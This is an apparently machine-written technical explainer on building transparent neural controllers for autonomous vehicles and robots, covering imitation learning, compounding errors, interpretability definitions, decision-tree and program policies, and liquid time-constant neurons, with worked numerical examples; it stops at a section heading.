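# Building transparent neural network controllers for robots and autonomous vehicles

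## What a neural control policy is and what makes one transparent

A neural control policy is a neural network that turns what a robot or vehicle senses into its next command, such as a steering angle, a speed, or a joint torque. Engineers choose the shape of the network rather than writing its rules, and a training procedure then adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights until the commands are roughly right. The resulting policy can drive well even if nobody, including its makers, can explain why it turned left. For a car, this raises two practical questions that people often confuse: can anyone understand what the policy computes, and will it keep working when conditions change?

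In robotics, a *policy* is the function that maps a robot's observations, and its memory of earlier ones, to its next command.

### One image, from camera to steering wheel

Lane keeping is a good example because the task is narrow. The controller in Hasani's doctoral thesis *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020) steered a Toyota Prius around a private test track at 4.47 metres per second (about 16 km/h). The network controlled only the steering.

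The controller processes 30 camera images a second. Each image is 200 by 78 pixels in three colours, or 46,800 numbers. These go into the *perception head*, a convolutional network, which uses layers of small filters that slide across the image and respond to local patterns such as edges. Each layer works on the output of the one before. After five such layers, a final compression leaves 32 numbers, and training alone determines what they encode.

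The 32 numbers pass to the control network, which in this case has only 19 neurons. The network is recurrent, so it combines the new numbers with its *hidden state*, the list of numbers it carries forward from the previous moment as memory. A network without memory computes each command from the current image alone, so a flash of glare can directly affect the steering. Hasani argues that a recurrent network can filter out such a disturbance. But memory also makes the network harder to inspect, because the same image can produce different commands depending on what came before it.

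The control network outputs one number, the curvature *y* of the path the car should follow. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend, so a bend with a radius of 50 metres has a curvature of 0.02 per metre. A formula then gives the angle of the steering wheel, α = K · arctan(L · y), where K is the ratio of the steering wheel's turn to the tyres' turn, and L is the distance between the car's axles. With an assumed K of 15 and L of 2.8 metres, the steering wheel must turn about 48 degrees for the 50-metre bend. The car moves 15 centimetres before the next image arrives and the calculation repeats.

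### Learning from a human driver

The weights come from *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to reproduce the commands a human expert gave in recorded situations. A person drives while the car records images and motion. For each image, software calculates the curvature the person drove, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between that curvature and the one the network predicts. IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains that the perception head and the control network are trained together. Imitation learning is attractive partly because demonstrations carry knowledge that is hard to put into rules. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

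This is curve fitting, which relies on the situations in use resembling those in the training data. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the two. Some of it comes from the environment, such as snow or an unfamiliar city. The policy also causes some of it, because each command changes the next image it receives. A careful human driver seldom strays half a metre from the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images from there and little guidance on how to get back.

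Whether a test exposes this depends on its design. In an *open-loop* test the policy only predicts commands on recorded data, and the score measures how close they come to the human's. In a *closed-loop* test the policy's own commands move the car, on a road or in a simulator, and so change what it observes next. (Some robotics papers, among them *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), use "open-loop" for carrying out several commands in a row without a fresh observation, which is a different matter.)

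A small calculation makes the difference concrete. Take three policies on a straight road. On recorded images, all from the centre of the lane, each makes the same small error: it outputs a curvature of 0.001 per metre where zero is correct, as if the road were a bend with a radius of one kilometre. Away from the centre the three behave differently. One makes the same error everywhere. Another gets worse in unfamiliar positions, by 0.002 for every metre off centre. The last steers back, by 0.01 for every metre off centre and 0.2 for every radian of heading error. For small angles, a constant curvature error *e* carries the car sideways by ½ · e · s² after *s* metres. At the speed of Hasani's test car, the distance from the centre of the lane grows like this (every other number is invented for the illustration):

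| Time | Distance driven | Same error everywhere | Error grows off centre | Steers back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 22 m | 0.25 m | 0.27 m | 0.07 m |
| 10 s | 45 m | 1.0 m | 1.4 m | 0.09 m |
| 15 s | 67 m | 2.2 m | 4.5 m | 0.10 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has about 85 centimetres to spare on each side. Two of the three cars cross the line within ten seconds. An open-loop test on the recorded images would give all three policies the same score.

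*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic analysis of how a policy's mistakes compound. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met, we would expect Tε mistakes over T steps by adding up the errors. In closed loop, the worst case is T²ε, because one mistake can put the policy in situations where it has learned nothing. Fifteen seconds at 30 images a second is 450 steps. With one error per thousand images, that means an expected 0.45 mistakes on recorded data and, at worst, about 200 on the road. Most tasks produce fewer mistakes than this worst case. However, the formula counts discrete mistakes, and the results can be worse for continuous commands such as steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) argues that the error can then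 grow exponentially with the length of the drive, even when both the expert and the policy are simple.

Ross and colleagues also proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The policy drives, the expert supplies the correct command for each situation the policy reaches, and training starts again on the enlarged dataset. By their analysis, mistakes then grow only roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

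Early evidence suggested that open-loop scores were a poor guide to driving quality. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), the version of a driving network with fewer open-loop errors drove far worse in closed loop, and *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) reported a weak correlation between prediction accuracy and driving quality. Newer open-loop scores do better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from recorded frames, with closed-loop results and found a rank correlation of 0.90. However, the comparison covered only eight methods, and some of them ranked differently in closed loop.

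A model can rank well and still drive badly. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four models produced successful plans on 86–95 per cent of turns in NAVSIM, but passed only 9–68 per cent in closed-loop simulators, under a more lenient rule. The paper also measured how errors compounded in one model. Inside junctions, its plans strayed more than the permitted distance from the human path on 2–3 per cent of images when it started from positions the human driver had reached, and on 12 per cent when it started from positions it had reached itself. Gao and colleagues then retrained an open-source lane-keeping model. Training on recorded drives raised its pass rate in one simulator from 19 to 51 per cent, and DAgger raised it to 76 per cent.

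### Three things "transparent" can mean

Demand for interpretable models arises, according to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, when test scores fail to capture what matters in use. Driving fits that description well. But people who ask for a transparent policy may be asking for quite different things, and Lipton's advice is to fix a definition before making any claim. (One of his definitions, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably converges. It matters less to someone inspecting a finished policy.)

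In the most demanding sense, a policy is transparent if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. Researchers can measure it, though no standard protocol exists; *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) gave people formulas and counted how often they picked the right output. Size matters more than the type of model, and Lipton points out that a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A person can easily work through a rule such as "steer towards the midpoint between the lane lines, in proportion to the distance from it", but not Hasani's controller, even though it is small. Its control network has 253 connections and advances in six small steps per image, so one steering command takes roughly 1,500 connection calculations,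 not counting those in the perception head.

When a policy passes, an engineer can check how it responds to situations that are not in any recording. An investigator can take the logged inputs, recompute by hand the command that caused a fatal accident, and identify the step that produced it. The safety driver, who sits behind the wheel during trials to take over when needed, has no time to do calculations during a trial but can learn the rule beforehand and know where it will fail.

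A policy too large for that can still consist of parts with identifiable roles. This is close to what Lipton calls decomposability, where every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A simulatable model is also decomposable, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes, but a decomposable model need not be simulatable. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) plotted one neuron's response during lane following against the car's sideways offset and heading error, and found finer control when the car was to the right of the lane centre. Hasani made a stronger claim about the 19-neuron controller, telling IST Austria that one can identify the role of every cell in any driving decision.

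That is its co-developer's claim, but Lipton's definition also requires readable inputs, a condition the network does not obviously meet. These neurons receive 32 unnamed numbers from the perception head, which has 79,420 trainable parameters, compared with 1,065 in the control network. One can describe what a neuron does on the road without being able to explain how the pixels led to it. Still, identifiable parts are very useful to an engineer, who can disable one and check whether the car's behaviour changes as expected from that part's supposed role. An investigator can compare a neuron's activity before a crash with its normal range. The safety driver benefits little unless someone makes the neuron's activity visible on a display.

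In the remaining sense of "transparent", the policy itself stays opaque but comes with an explanation. This can be a sentence, a named concept, or a saliency map, which is an image marking the pixels that the output is estimated to depend on. CW-Net, a large driving planner, takes this general approach with human-named concepts. The value of the approach depends on whether the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it identifies what actually produced the decision, so that changing that cause would change the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. For example, a second network trained to write the explanations a person would write will produce plausible ones, but nothing ensures that they identify what produced the decision.

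When a car brakes and its display shows "pedestrian ahead", the policy may have braked for a shadow even if a pedestrian is there. Erasing the pedestrian from the image and running the policy again is a fair test, but a single trial covers only that case. A saliency map also covers only one case, and Lipton warns that moving one pixel may give a very different map.

At speed, a short, faithful message is probably the only kind of transparency that can help a safety driver decide whether to take over. A convincing but false message is worse than none, because it can persuade the driver not to take over. A faithful explanation also shows an engineer which data or component needs work and helps an investigator assign blame. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where there are legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful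 Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists the purposes of explanations: predicting later decisions, checking the system, correcting it, assigning blame, justifying and persuading. An explanation only has to be plausible to persuade. The list comes from research on language models and human explanation, so applying it to test drivers and crash investigators is reasoning by analogy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not rely on black-box models, even when they come with explanations.

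### Transparency and robustness are separate properties

A robust policy keeps working when conditions change. A single network may well be both robust and transparent, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Writing on small driving networks tends to treat the two together. Hasani's definition of interpretability includes robustness, along with fairness, usability and trust, and *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, the journal article that grew out of the thesis, claims superior interpretability and robustness in the same sentence.

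The invented policy in the table whose error grows off centre shows why. It is a single line of algebra that anyone can work through, but it leaves the road sooner than the other two. Lipton gives a real example from outside driving. The American credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression, a simple statistical model, partly because people can interpret it. Borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't improve their ability to repay.

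Human drivers are the opposite case. Gao and colleagues found that, on the turns where the driving models failed, replays of human drives had pass rates of 88–100 per cent. Replaying a drive on the same road is more an upper bound on performance than a test of adaptability, but few people will dispute that humans cope with changed conditions better than these models do. Yet nobody can step through a driver's computation or name the role of each neuron, and, as Lipton observes, how people explain their decisions may differ from how they make them.

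Transparency can show people where to look for weaknesses. An engineer who can see that a policy depends on painted lane lines knows to test it on a road without them, though the policy might pass or fail that test.

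## Choosing between rules, small networks and explained large networks

Designers should first decide whether the policy will be a set of rules that people can read in full (such as a decision tree or a short program), a network small enough to study neuron by neuron, or a large network with explanations attached. They should decide this early because making a finished network readable usually means building a second model, which may not behave like the first.

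### Rudin's argument and the problem of images

Rudin (2018; journal version 2019) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, a user can't tell when to distrust it. Even full agreement does not make an explanation faithful, because a second model can reproduce the outputs from different inputs.

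Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find faults in the data, which improved the results far more than the choice of algorithm did. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that needs more than 130 factors. The claim also has theoretical support, because finite data often leave many models about equally accurate, and a larger set of such models is more likely to contain a readable one.

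These cases come mostly from criminal justice, energy and finance, where each input is a named column, and the claim is strongest for such data. The theoretical argument is also weaker for control, because it relies on the number of models that score well on a dataset. The three invented steering policies in the previous section showed that such scores are a poor guide to how well a model drives.

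Camera input is a bigger problem for rules. Hasani's controller receives 46,800 numbers per image. The result of a rule that tests whether one pixel is brighter than some threshold would change when a cloud passes. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a lane line at noon, at dusk and in rain, so the policy needs features learned in training. Rudin accepts that using only a few pixels makes no sense, and points to networks that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes, such as the head of a particular bird. These were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But the example is bird classification, not steering, and training still determines what counts as similar.

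A practical compromise is to split the policy. A learned perception head estimates a few named quantities, such as the offset from the lane centre, and a readable rule turns them into a command. The perception head remains opaque, so the rule is only as good as the estimates it receives. (A concept bottleneck builds a similar split into a large network.)

Rudin also proposes two regulations. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally good interpretable model exists. The milder one would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A design team can easily adopt the milder rule itself by training a decision tree on the same named inputs and recording the difference in accuracy.

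### Extracting a tree from a network

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each internal node compares one input with a threshold to choose the left or right branch, and the leaf at the end holds the command. Good trees are hard to find because, as *SPOT* (2025) notes, the number of possible trees grows combinatorially with depth. A small change to a threshold also tends to change either nothing or a whole command, so ordinary network training has no gradient to follow.

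Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, start instead from a network that already performs well. Their algorithm, VIPER, is a version of DAgger with the network as the expert. In each round, a standard tree-building algorithm fits a new decision tree to a weighted sample of all the data so far. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

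VIPER differs from DAgger in how it weights situations. The networks are trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase a score called the reward. This training often produces an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward expected after action *a* in situation *s*. VIPER weights each situation by V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total reward expected if the network chooses the action and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose that on an empty straight road the expected total reward is 100 if the network chooses the action and 98 after the worst action, while beside a ditch the figures are 90 and 0. The weights are then 2 and 90, so the ditch is 45 times as likely to enter the sample. As a result, few nodes are used for situations where almost any action will do.

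VIPER produced a 769-node tree that achieved a perfect score on the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

For a simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 trial games. A solver then found a fault that these tests had missed: from one starting position near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, so extracting the tree had introduced it. Adding one node at the top of the tree removed the fault, and the solver proved in about five seconds that the repaired tree never loses the simplified game. A network of ordinary size would have been much harder to check.

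An extracted tree makes a controller transparent only if the tree itself controls the robot or vehicle. If the network keeps control and the tree only describes it, Rudin's objection applies in full. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also points out that extracted trees perform poorly when no tree approximates the expert well, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) extracts a tree from a network and then prunes it systematically to reduce its size.

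### Policies written as programs

A program can do things that a plain tree cannot, such as adding up recent sensor readings. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) generated programs that drive a simulated racing car. An engineer writes a *sketch*, a template that limits which programs are allowed. Here the sketch allowed if-then conditions that switch between PID controllers, standard controllers that combine the current error, the sum of recent errors and the error's rate of change. The researchers then searched for an allowed program whose commands were close to those of a trained network. As in DAgger, they also gathered new situations, with the network as the expert. Without these new situations, or without the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a race.

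The resulting acceleration program uses two of the 29 available sensors. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the target engine speed is 0.44 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise 0.40. The command is then

3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed).

If the vehicle is on the centre line and its engine speed has just fallen from 0.41 to 0.40, the last term adds 0.49 and the first only 0.16, so a reader can see that the program mainly resists changes in engine speed.

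The readable program drove more slowly than the network, taking 62 seconds per lap rather than 54 on the easier track and 2:39 rather than 1:50 on the harder one. But it finished on all four unfamiliar tracks, while the network crashed on every one. This looked like good evidence that programs generalise better.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that slower driving was the reason. They halved the weight of forward speed in the reward and trained new networks. On the easier track, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete laps, and 76 and 69 per cent of those also finished the two corresponding unfamiliar tracks. On the harder track, only 4 of 15 learned, but all four transferred. The original comparison is therefore weak evidence about programs as such. But many of the new networks never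 learned even the training track, which is a drawback for anyone who has to produce a working one.

### Trees that train like networks

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, train the tree directly and need no network to copy. Their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) build on an older idea, the differentiable tree, in which every node makes a soft decision based on all inputs:

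p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w · x − b)))

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *w* their weights, *b* a threshold, α the steepness and *p* the probability of taking the "true" branch. A small change in a weight changes the output slightly, so ordinary gradient training works. But a tree that takes every branch at once is hard to read. Earlier methods made the tree crisp after training by keeping only the largest weight at each node and forcing a yes-or-no answer. This produced a different policy from the trained one, and on a lane-keeping task it reduced the average reward from 465 to about −43,500.

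ICCTs are crisp throughout training. In the paper's example, a node has inputs (2, 3), weights (2, 1), *b* = 1 and α = 1. The first weight is larger, so the node ignores the second input and computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. This gives a probability of 0.95, so the node takes the "true" branch. The node can be written as the rule "first input greater than 0.5".

Choosing the largest weight has no useful gradient, so training uses the straight-through trick. The tree computes its command with the hard choice, but the update uses the gradient of a soft version. In the example, the soft version gives the first input a share of 73 per cent and the second 27 per cent, so training keeps adjusting both weights and the second input can still replace the first. The leaves contain short linear formulas. In the sparse versions, these formulas are limited to one, two or three inputs, which are selected with the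 same trick.

The tests covered a pole-balancing task, a lunar lander and four driving tasks: steering in a curving lane, and smoothing traffic on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring and a figure of eight. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), the first version of the work, also demonstrated a tree on physical robots, in a figure of eight with 14 small cars.

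The abstract's main claim is a gain of up to 33 per cent with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The 33 per cent comes from the multi-lane ring and compares the best tree with the average of three networks, one of which did very badly. The gain over the best network is about 3 per cent. The reduction in parameters also depends on the comparison. In lane keeping, a network with 127 parameters scored 475, and a tree with 125 parameters scored 459. The advantage of trees is therefore that people can read and check them, not that they are inherently smaller.

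Paleja and colleagues also simulated a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, where the car joins from one ramp and leaves by another. The policy received 19 named numbers, including the distance and speed of nearby vehicles, and controlled acceleration and steering. These are the results over ten runs for three of the five trees and all three networks:

| Policy | Parameters | Average reward | Unsafe lane changes | Collisions |
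|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 inputs per leaf | 23 | 900 | 7 | 0 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 input per leaf | 33 | 859 | 30 | 0 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 inputs per leaf | 49 | 911 | 0 | 0 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 | 0 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 | 1 |

"Collision" here means braking harder than 10 m/s², because the simulator prevents real collisions. Ten runs are too few to rank policies whose rewards differ by 1 per cent. Still, the tree with 30 unsafe lane changes is easier to read than the one with none, a useful warning that a readable controller can be unsafe. On a model of Interstate 280 in California, two of the six trees scored significantly higher than the networks.

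In the user study, 34 people calculated a policy's two outputs by hand for three sets of inputs. They were faster and more accurate with the tree than with a neural network, and they rated the tree more interpretable. Rules written out as paragraphs did about as well as the tree diagram. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic helped. This is good evidence of simulatability in Lipton's sense, but the participants did not have to find a dangerous rule or predict a failure, which are the tasks an engineer needs a readable policy for.

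### Checking a small steering tree

A hypothetical tree for a straight road shows what checking involves. Its inputs are the car's offset *d* from the lane centre (in metres, positive to the left) and heading error θ (in radians, positive when the car points left). Its output is the curvature *y*, also positive to the left.

- If d > 0.4, then y = −0.012 − 0.2θ.
- Otherwise, if d < −0.4, then y = 0.012 − 0.2θ.
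- Otherwise, y = −0.01d − 0.2θ.

If a car is 0.6 metres left of centre and pointing 0.02 radians to the left, y = −0.012 − 0.004 = −0.016, which is a right-hand bend with a radius of about 62 metres.

Now suppose an engineer wants limits for every position inside the lane, with *d* between −0.85 and 0.85 and θ between −0.1 and 0.1. There are infinitely many such positions, but only three leaves. Each leaf covers a rectangle of inputs, and a linear formula takes its highest and lowest values at the corners:

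| Offset d | Lowest y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.85 | −0.032 | 0.008 |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.024 | 0.024 |
| −0.85 to −0.4 | −0.008 | 0.032 |

The policy provably never commands a bend tighter than 31 metres. Paleja and colleagues show that for larger trees, the work of verification grows only in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. Exact verification of neural networks, however, is NP-complete, so no known method avoids faster-than-polynomial growth in the worst case.

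The engineer might also require that a car more than 40 centimetres left of centre never steers further left. This check fails because the output of the first row reaches 0.008. Solving −0.012 − 0.2θ > 0 gives θ < −0.06, so the car violates the requirement only when it already points back towards the centre by more than 3.4 degrees. It is sensible for the car to straighten up at that point, so the engineer should correct the requirement rather than the tree.

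Reading the tree also reveals two faults. The first is that the curvature jumps from −0.004 to −0.012 at d = 0.4 and θ = 0. With the steering formula from the previous section, this jerks the steering wheel by about 19 degrees each time the car crosses that line. Changing 0.012 to 0.004 in both outer leaves removes the jump. The second fault is that the inputs don't include speed. A curvature of 0.032 is gentle at 16 km/h, but at 108 km/h it would require a sideways acceleration of 29 m/s², about three times gravity, which no ordinary car can achieve.

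All these limits apply to single commands. Proving that the car stays in its lane also requires a model of how it moves.

### Where readable policies fail

Trees and programs are understandable only if readers know what their inputs mean. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) fitted trees and linear formulas to agents that play Atari games. One formula for Ms. Pac-Man has only eight terms, but its variables have numbered names such as x₂ and x₅, so readers can't interpret it without knowing what each variable measures.

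A plain tree also lacks memory, because it computes each command from the current inputs alone. Engineers can add the previous command or a few earlier readings as inputs, or use a state machine, which is a small set of modes with rules for switching between them. To leave a tight parking space, a car using a state machine drives forwards and left until the gap in front is too small, then backwards and right, and repeats. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 such machines and 15 networks on this task. The machines succeeded from 26 per cent of starting positions in training and 16 per cent in tighter spaces, while the networks' success rate fell from 86 to 18 per cent. Only two policies, both state machines, solved every test case, so these results don't show that either approach has solved parking.

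In the same paper, a language model wrote programs to find paths through a sparse maze. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works on mazes of any size, while recurrent networks mostly failed even on mazes of the size they were trained on. But the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, which a robot can't do.

Decision trees often become too large to read. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. A computer can check a tree that size, but no person will read it. Trees grow partly because each node tests only one input, so they need many small steps to approximate a diagonal boundary. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) dealt with this on the pole-balancing task by adding a hand-made input for how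 urgently the pole needs correcting, which lets the tree represent diagonal boundaries directly. This works well when engineers know the physics, but designing such an input is much harder for a junction full of pedestrians.

### Matching the policy to the task

In control tasks, the performance lost by making a policy readable ranges from none on Pong to a 45 per cent longer lap time on the harder racing track. All these figures come from tasks with named inputs. The table lists suggested policies to try first. Its last two rows rely on methods covered in later sections: liquid networks, whose neurons respond at speeds that depend on the input, and barrier functions, which correct commands that would take the system out of a safe region.

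| Input | Memory needed | Who must understand it | Proof needed | Policy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few named quantities | None | Engineer, investigator and safety driver | Limits on every command | Small tree with linear leaves |
| A few named quantities | Recent readings or distinct phases | Engineer and investigator | Limits on commands or on switching | Short program or state machine |
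| Many named quantities, such as joint angles | None | Nobody has to read all of it | Limits on every command | Large extracted tree, checked by computer |
| Camera images that reduce to a few named quantities | Little | Engineer and investigator | Limits on the control part only | Perception head followed by a tree or program |
| Camera images that need learned features, for a narrow task | Continuous | Engineer who can study neurons | None, or limits on the small control network | Small recurrent network, such as a liquid network |
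| Several cameras in mixed traffic | Long | Safety driver and investigator, through explanations | Limits enforced from outside | Large network with a concept bottleneck, plus a barrier function |

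## How liquid neurons compute

Liquid networks, the small recurrent networks suggested above for narrow tasks with camera images, are named for neurons whose speed of response depends on the input. In the original version, every neuron follows the same short differential equation, which is much of the reason for calling these networks transparent. A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes, and a computer finds the quantity itself by adding up many small changes.

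### From a leaky neuron to a liquid one

The simplest model is the leaky neuron, which dates from 1907. Its state *x* is a single number that stands for the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, and it changes at the rate

dx/dt = −x/τ + S

where *S* is the incoming signal. The first term is a leak that returns *x* to zero. The time constant τ, in seconds, sets the speed: without a signal, 37 per cent of *x* is left after τ seconds and 14 per cent after 2τ. With a steady signal, *x* settles at τS, where the two terms cancel, and covers about 63 per cent of the distance in τ seconds.

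The continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN) joins such neurons together:

dx/dt = −x/τ + f(x, I, θ)

Now *x* is the whole hidden state, *I* is the list of inputs (32 numbers in Hasani's controller) and θ is the set of trained weights. The function *f* is a small neural network, often a weighted sum followed by a squashing function. Funahashi and Nakamura proved in 1993 that a large enough CT-RNN can approximate any smooth dynamical system over a finite time (recounted in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*, Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao, 2026). But each neuron's time constant doesn't change while the network runs, so a neuron slow enough to filter out glare is also slow to respond to a bend.

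The neural ordinary differential equation, introduced in 2018, drops the leak and lets a network set the whole rate of change: dx/dt = f(x, I, t, θ). This is more flexible, but nothing in the formula guarantees that *x* returns to rest, and there is no time constant to read.

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, kept the leak and changed the signal to S = f · (A − x), where *A* is a constant learned in training. Here *f* is a rate, in units of "per second", at which the signal moves *x* towards *A*. The effect fades as *x* approaches *A*. Substituting this signal into the leaky neuron gives the equation of the liquid time-constant network (LTC):

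dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

The symbols have counterparts in a nerve cell. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) used these counterparts to derive an earlier version of the equation in *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators*. The time constant τ is the membrane's capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) divided by its leak conductance (how easily charge escapes). The rate *f* is a synapse's maximum strength divided by the capacitance, then multiplied by a sigmoid, a smooth switch from 0 to 1 that depends on the sending neuron's state. *A* is the synapse's reversal potential, the voltage at which current through the synapse stops. It determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

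### Reading one neuron

Suppose *f* stays constant for a moment. The equation then has the form dx/dt = −ax + b, with a = 1/τ + f and b = fA, and its solution is

x(t) = b/a + (x(0) − b/a) · e^(−at)

So *x* moves towards b/a with a time constant of 1/a. Written out:

- effective time constant = τ / (1 + τf)
- resting value = fA / (1/τ + f)

For a neuron with τ = 1 second and A = 1, the two quantities change with *f* like this:

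| f (per second) | Effective time constant | Resting value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 s | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 s | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 s | 0.8 |

If a bend comes into view and *f* jumps from 0 to 4, the neuron's state moves 63 per cent of the way to 0.8 in a fifth of a second. When the bend ends and *f* returns to 0, the state takes one second to lose 63 per cent of its value.

This faster response is a disadvantage when the signal is glare. If *f* jumps to 4 for a single image, a thirtieth of a second, *x* reaches 0.12. A neuron with a fixed time constant of 1 second and the same resting value would reach only 0.03. The liquid neuron responds faster to both glare and a real bend, so training has to find an *f* that distinguishes the two.

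The formulas also link a neuron's speed to its resting value. With one synapse, the resting value equals A × (1 − effective time constant / τ), so a neuron that responds quickly must also rest close to *A*. With several synapses, the two can vary more independently. Each synapse adds its own term f(A − x), the rates add up, and the resting value becomes an average of the reversal potentials, weighted by those rates, with the leak counting as a pull towards zero. If an exciting synapse (A = 1) is active at 3 per second and an inhibiting one (A = −1) at 1 per second, the same neuron still has a time constant of 0.2 seconds, but its resting value is (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4.

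### Limits on speed and state

An inspector would like to know these quantities for every possible input, and Hasani and colleagues prove two theorems about them. The first bounds the effective time constant of neuron *i*:

τᵢ / (1 + τᵢWᵢ) ≤ effective time constant ≤ τᵢ

Here Wᵢ is the largest value *f* can take for that neuron. The second bounds its state, where the minimum and maximum of *A* are over the neuron's synapses:

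min(0, Aᵢ min) ≤ xᵢ(t) ≤ max(0, Aᵢ max)

In the example, with *f* between 0 and 4, the time constant stays between 0.2 and 1 second and the state between 0 and 1, whatever the camera image. One can't read such limits directly from a neural differential equation, but they don't guarantee that the resulting command is correct.

The proofs assume that *f* is a sigmoid scaled by a positive weight, so it can't be negative, and that the state starts inside its range. The condition on *f* is easy to overlook because the same paper lists tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, as a possible choice. With τ = 2 seconds and f = −0.8, the factor 1/τ + f is −0.3, so the leak term makes any deviation from the balance point double every 2.3 seconds. With a ReLU, which is never negative but has no upper limit, the bound on the state still holds, but the time constant can come arbitrarily close to zero. An engineer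 who wants to rely on the theorems should therefore first check which squashing function the code uses.

### Computing the equation in steps

In a network, *f* changes continually, so software advances the equation in small steps. The simplest method, explicit Euler, multiplies the current rate of change by the step length Δt and adds the result to the state. For the example neuron at x = 0 with *f* = 4, a step of 0.1 seconds gives 0.4, while the exact answer is 0.315. Longer steps give worse results. With steps of 0.5 seconds, the state goes to 2, then −1, then 3.5, and the swings keep growing.

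LTC equations are stiff, which means that fast and slow changes occur together and standard solvers need very short steps. In one test of randomly weighted networks with ReLU, a variable-step solver took an average of 57 steps per input for the LTC, compared with 4 for the CT-RNN and 1.3 for the neural differential equation. Hasani and colleagues therefore designed a *fused solver*. It uses the old state to calculate *f* but the new, still unknown state wherever *x* appears linearly, and the resulting equation is simple enough to solve by hand:

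x(t + Δt) = (x(t) + Δt · fA) / (1 + Δt · (1/τ + f))

For the example neuron, this gives 0.4/1.5 = 0.267, which is about a sixth below the exact value, but the formula can't overshoot. It is a weighted average of the old state, *A* and zero, so as long as *f* is not negative, the state stays within the theorem's limits at any step length, which explicit Euler does not guarantee.

Shorter steps improve the accuracy. Hasani's controller takes six steps per image, and dividing the 0.1 seconds into six gives 0.305. The step length matters to an inspector because the car runs these steps rather than solving the equation exactly. With a single fused step of 0.1 seconds, the example neuron behaves as if its time constant were 0.25 seconds instead of 0.2. With six steps, it behaves as if the time constant were about 0.21 seconds. Anyone who quotes a time constant should calculate it for the step length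 in use.

### Replacing the equation with a formula

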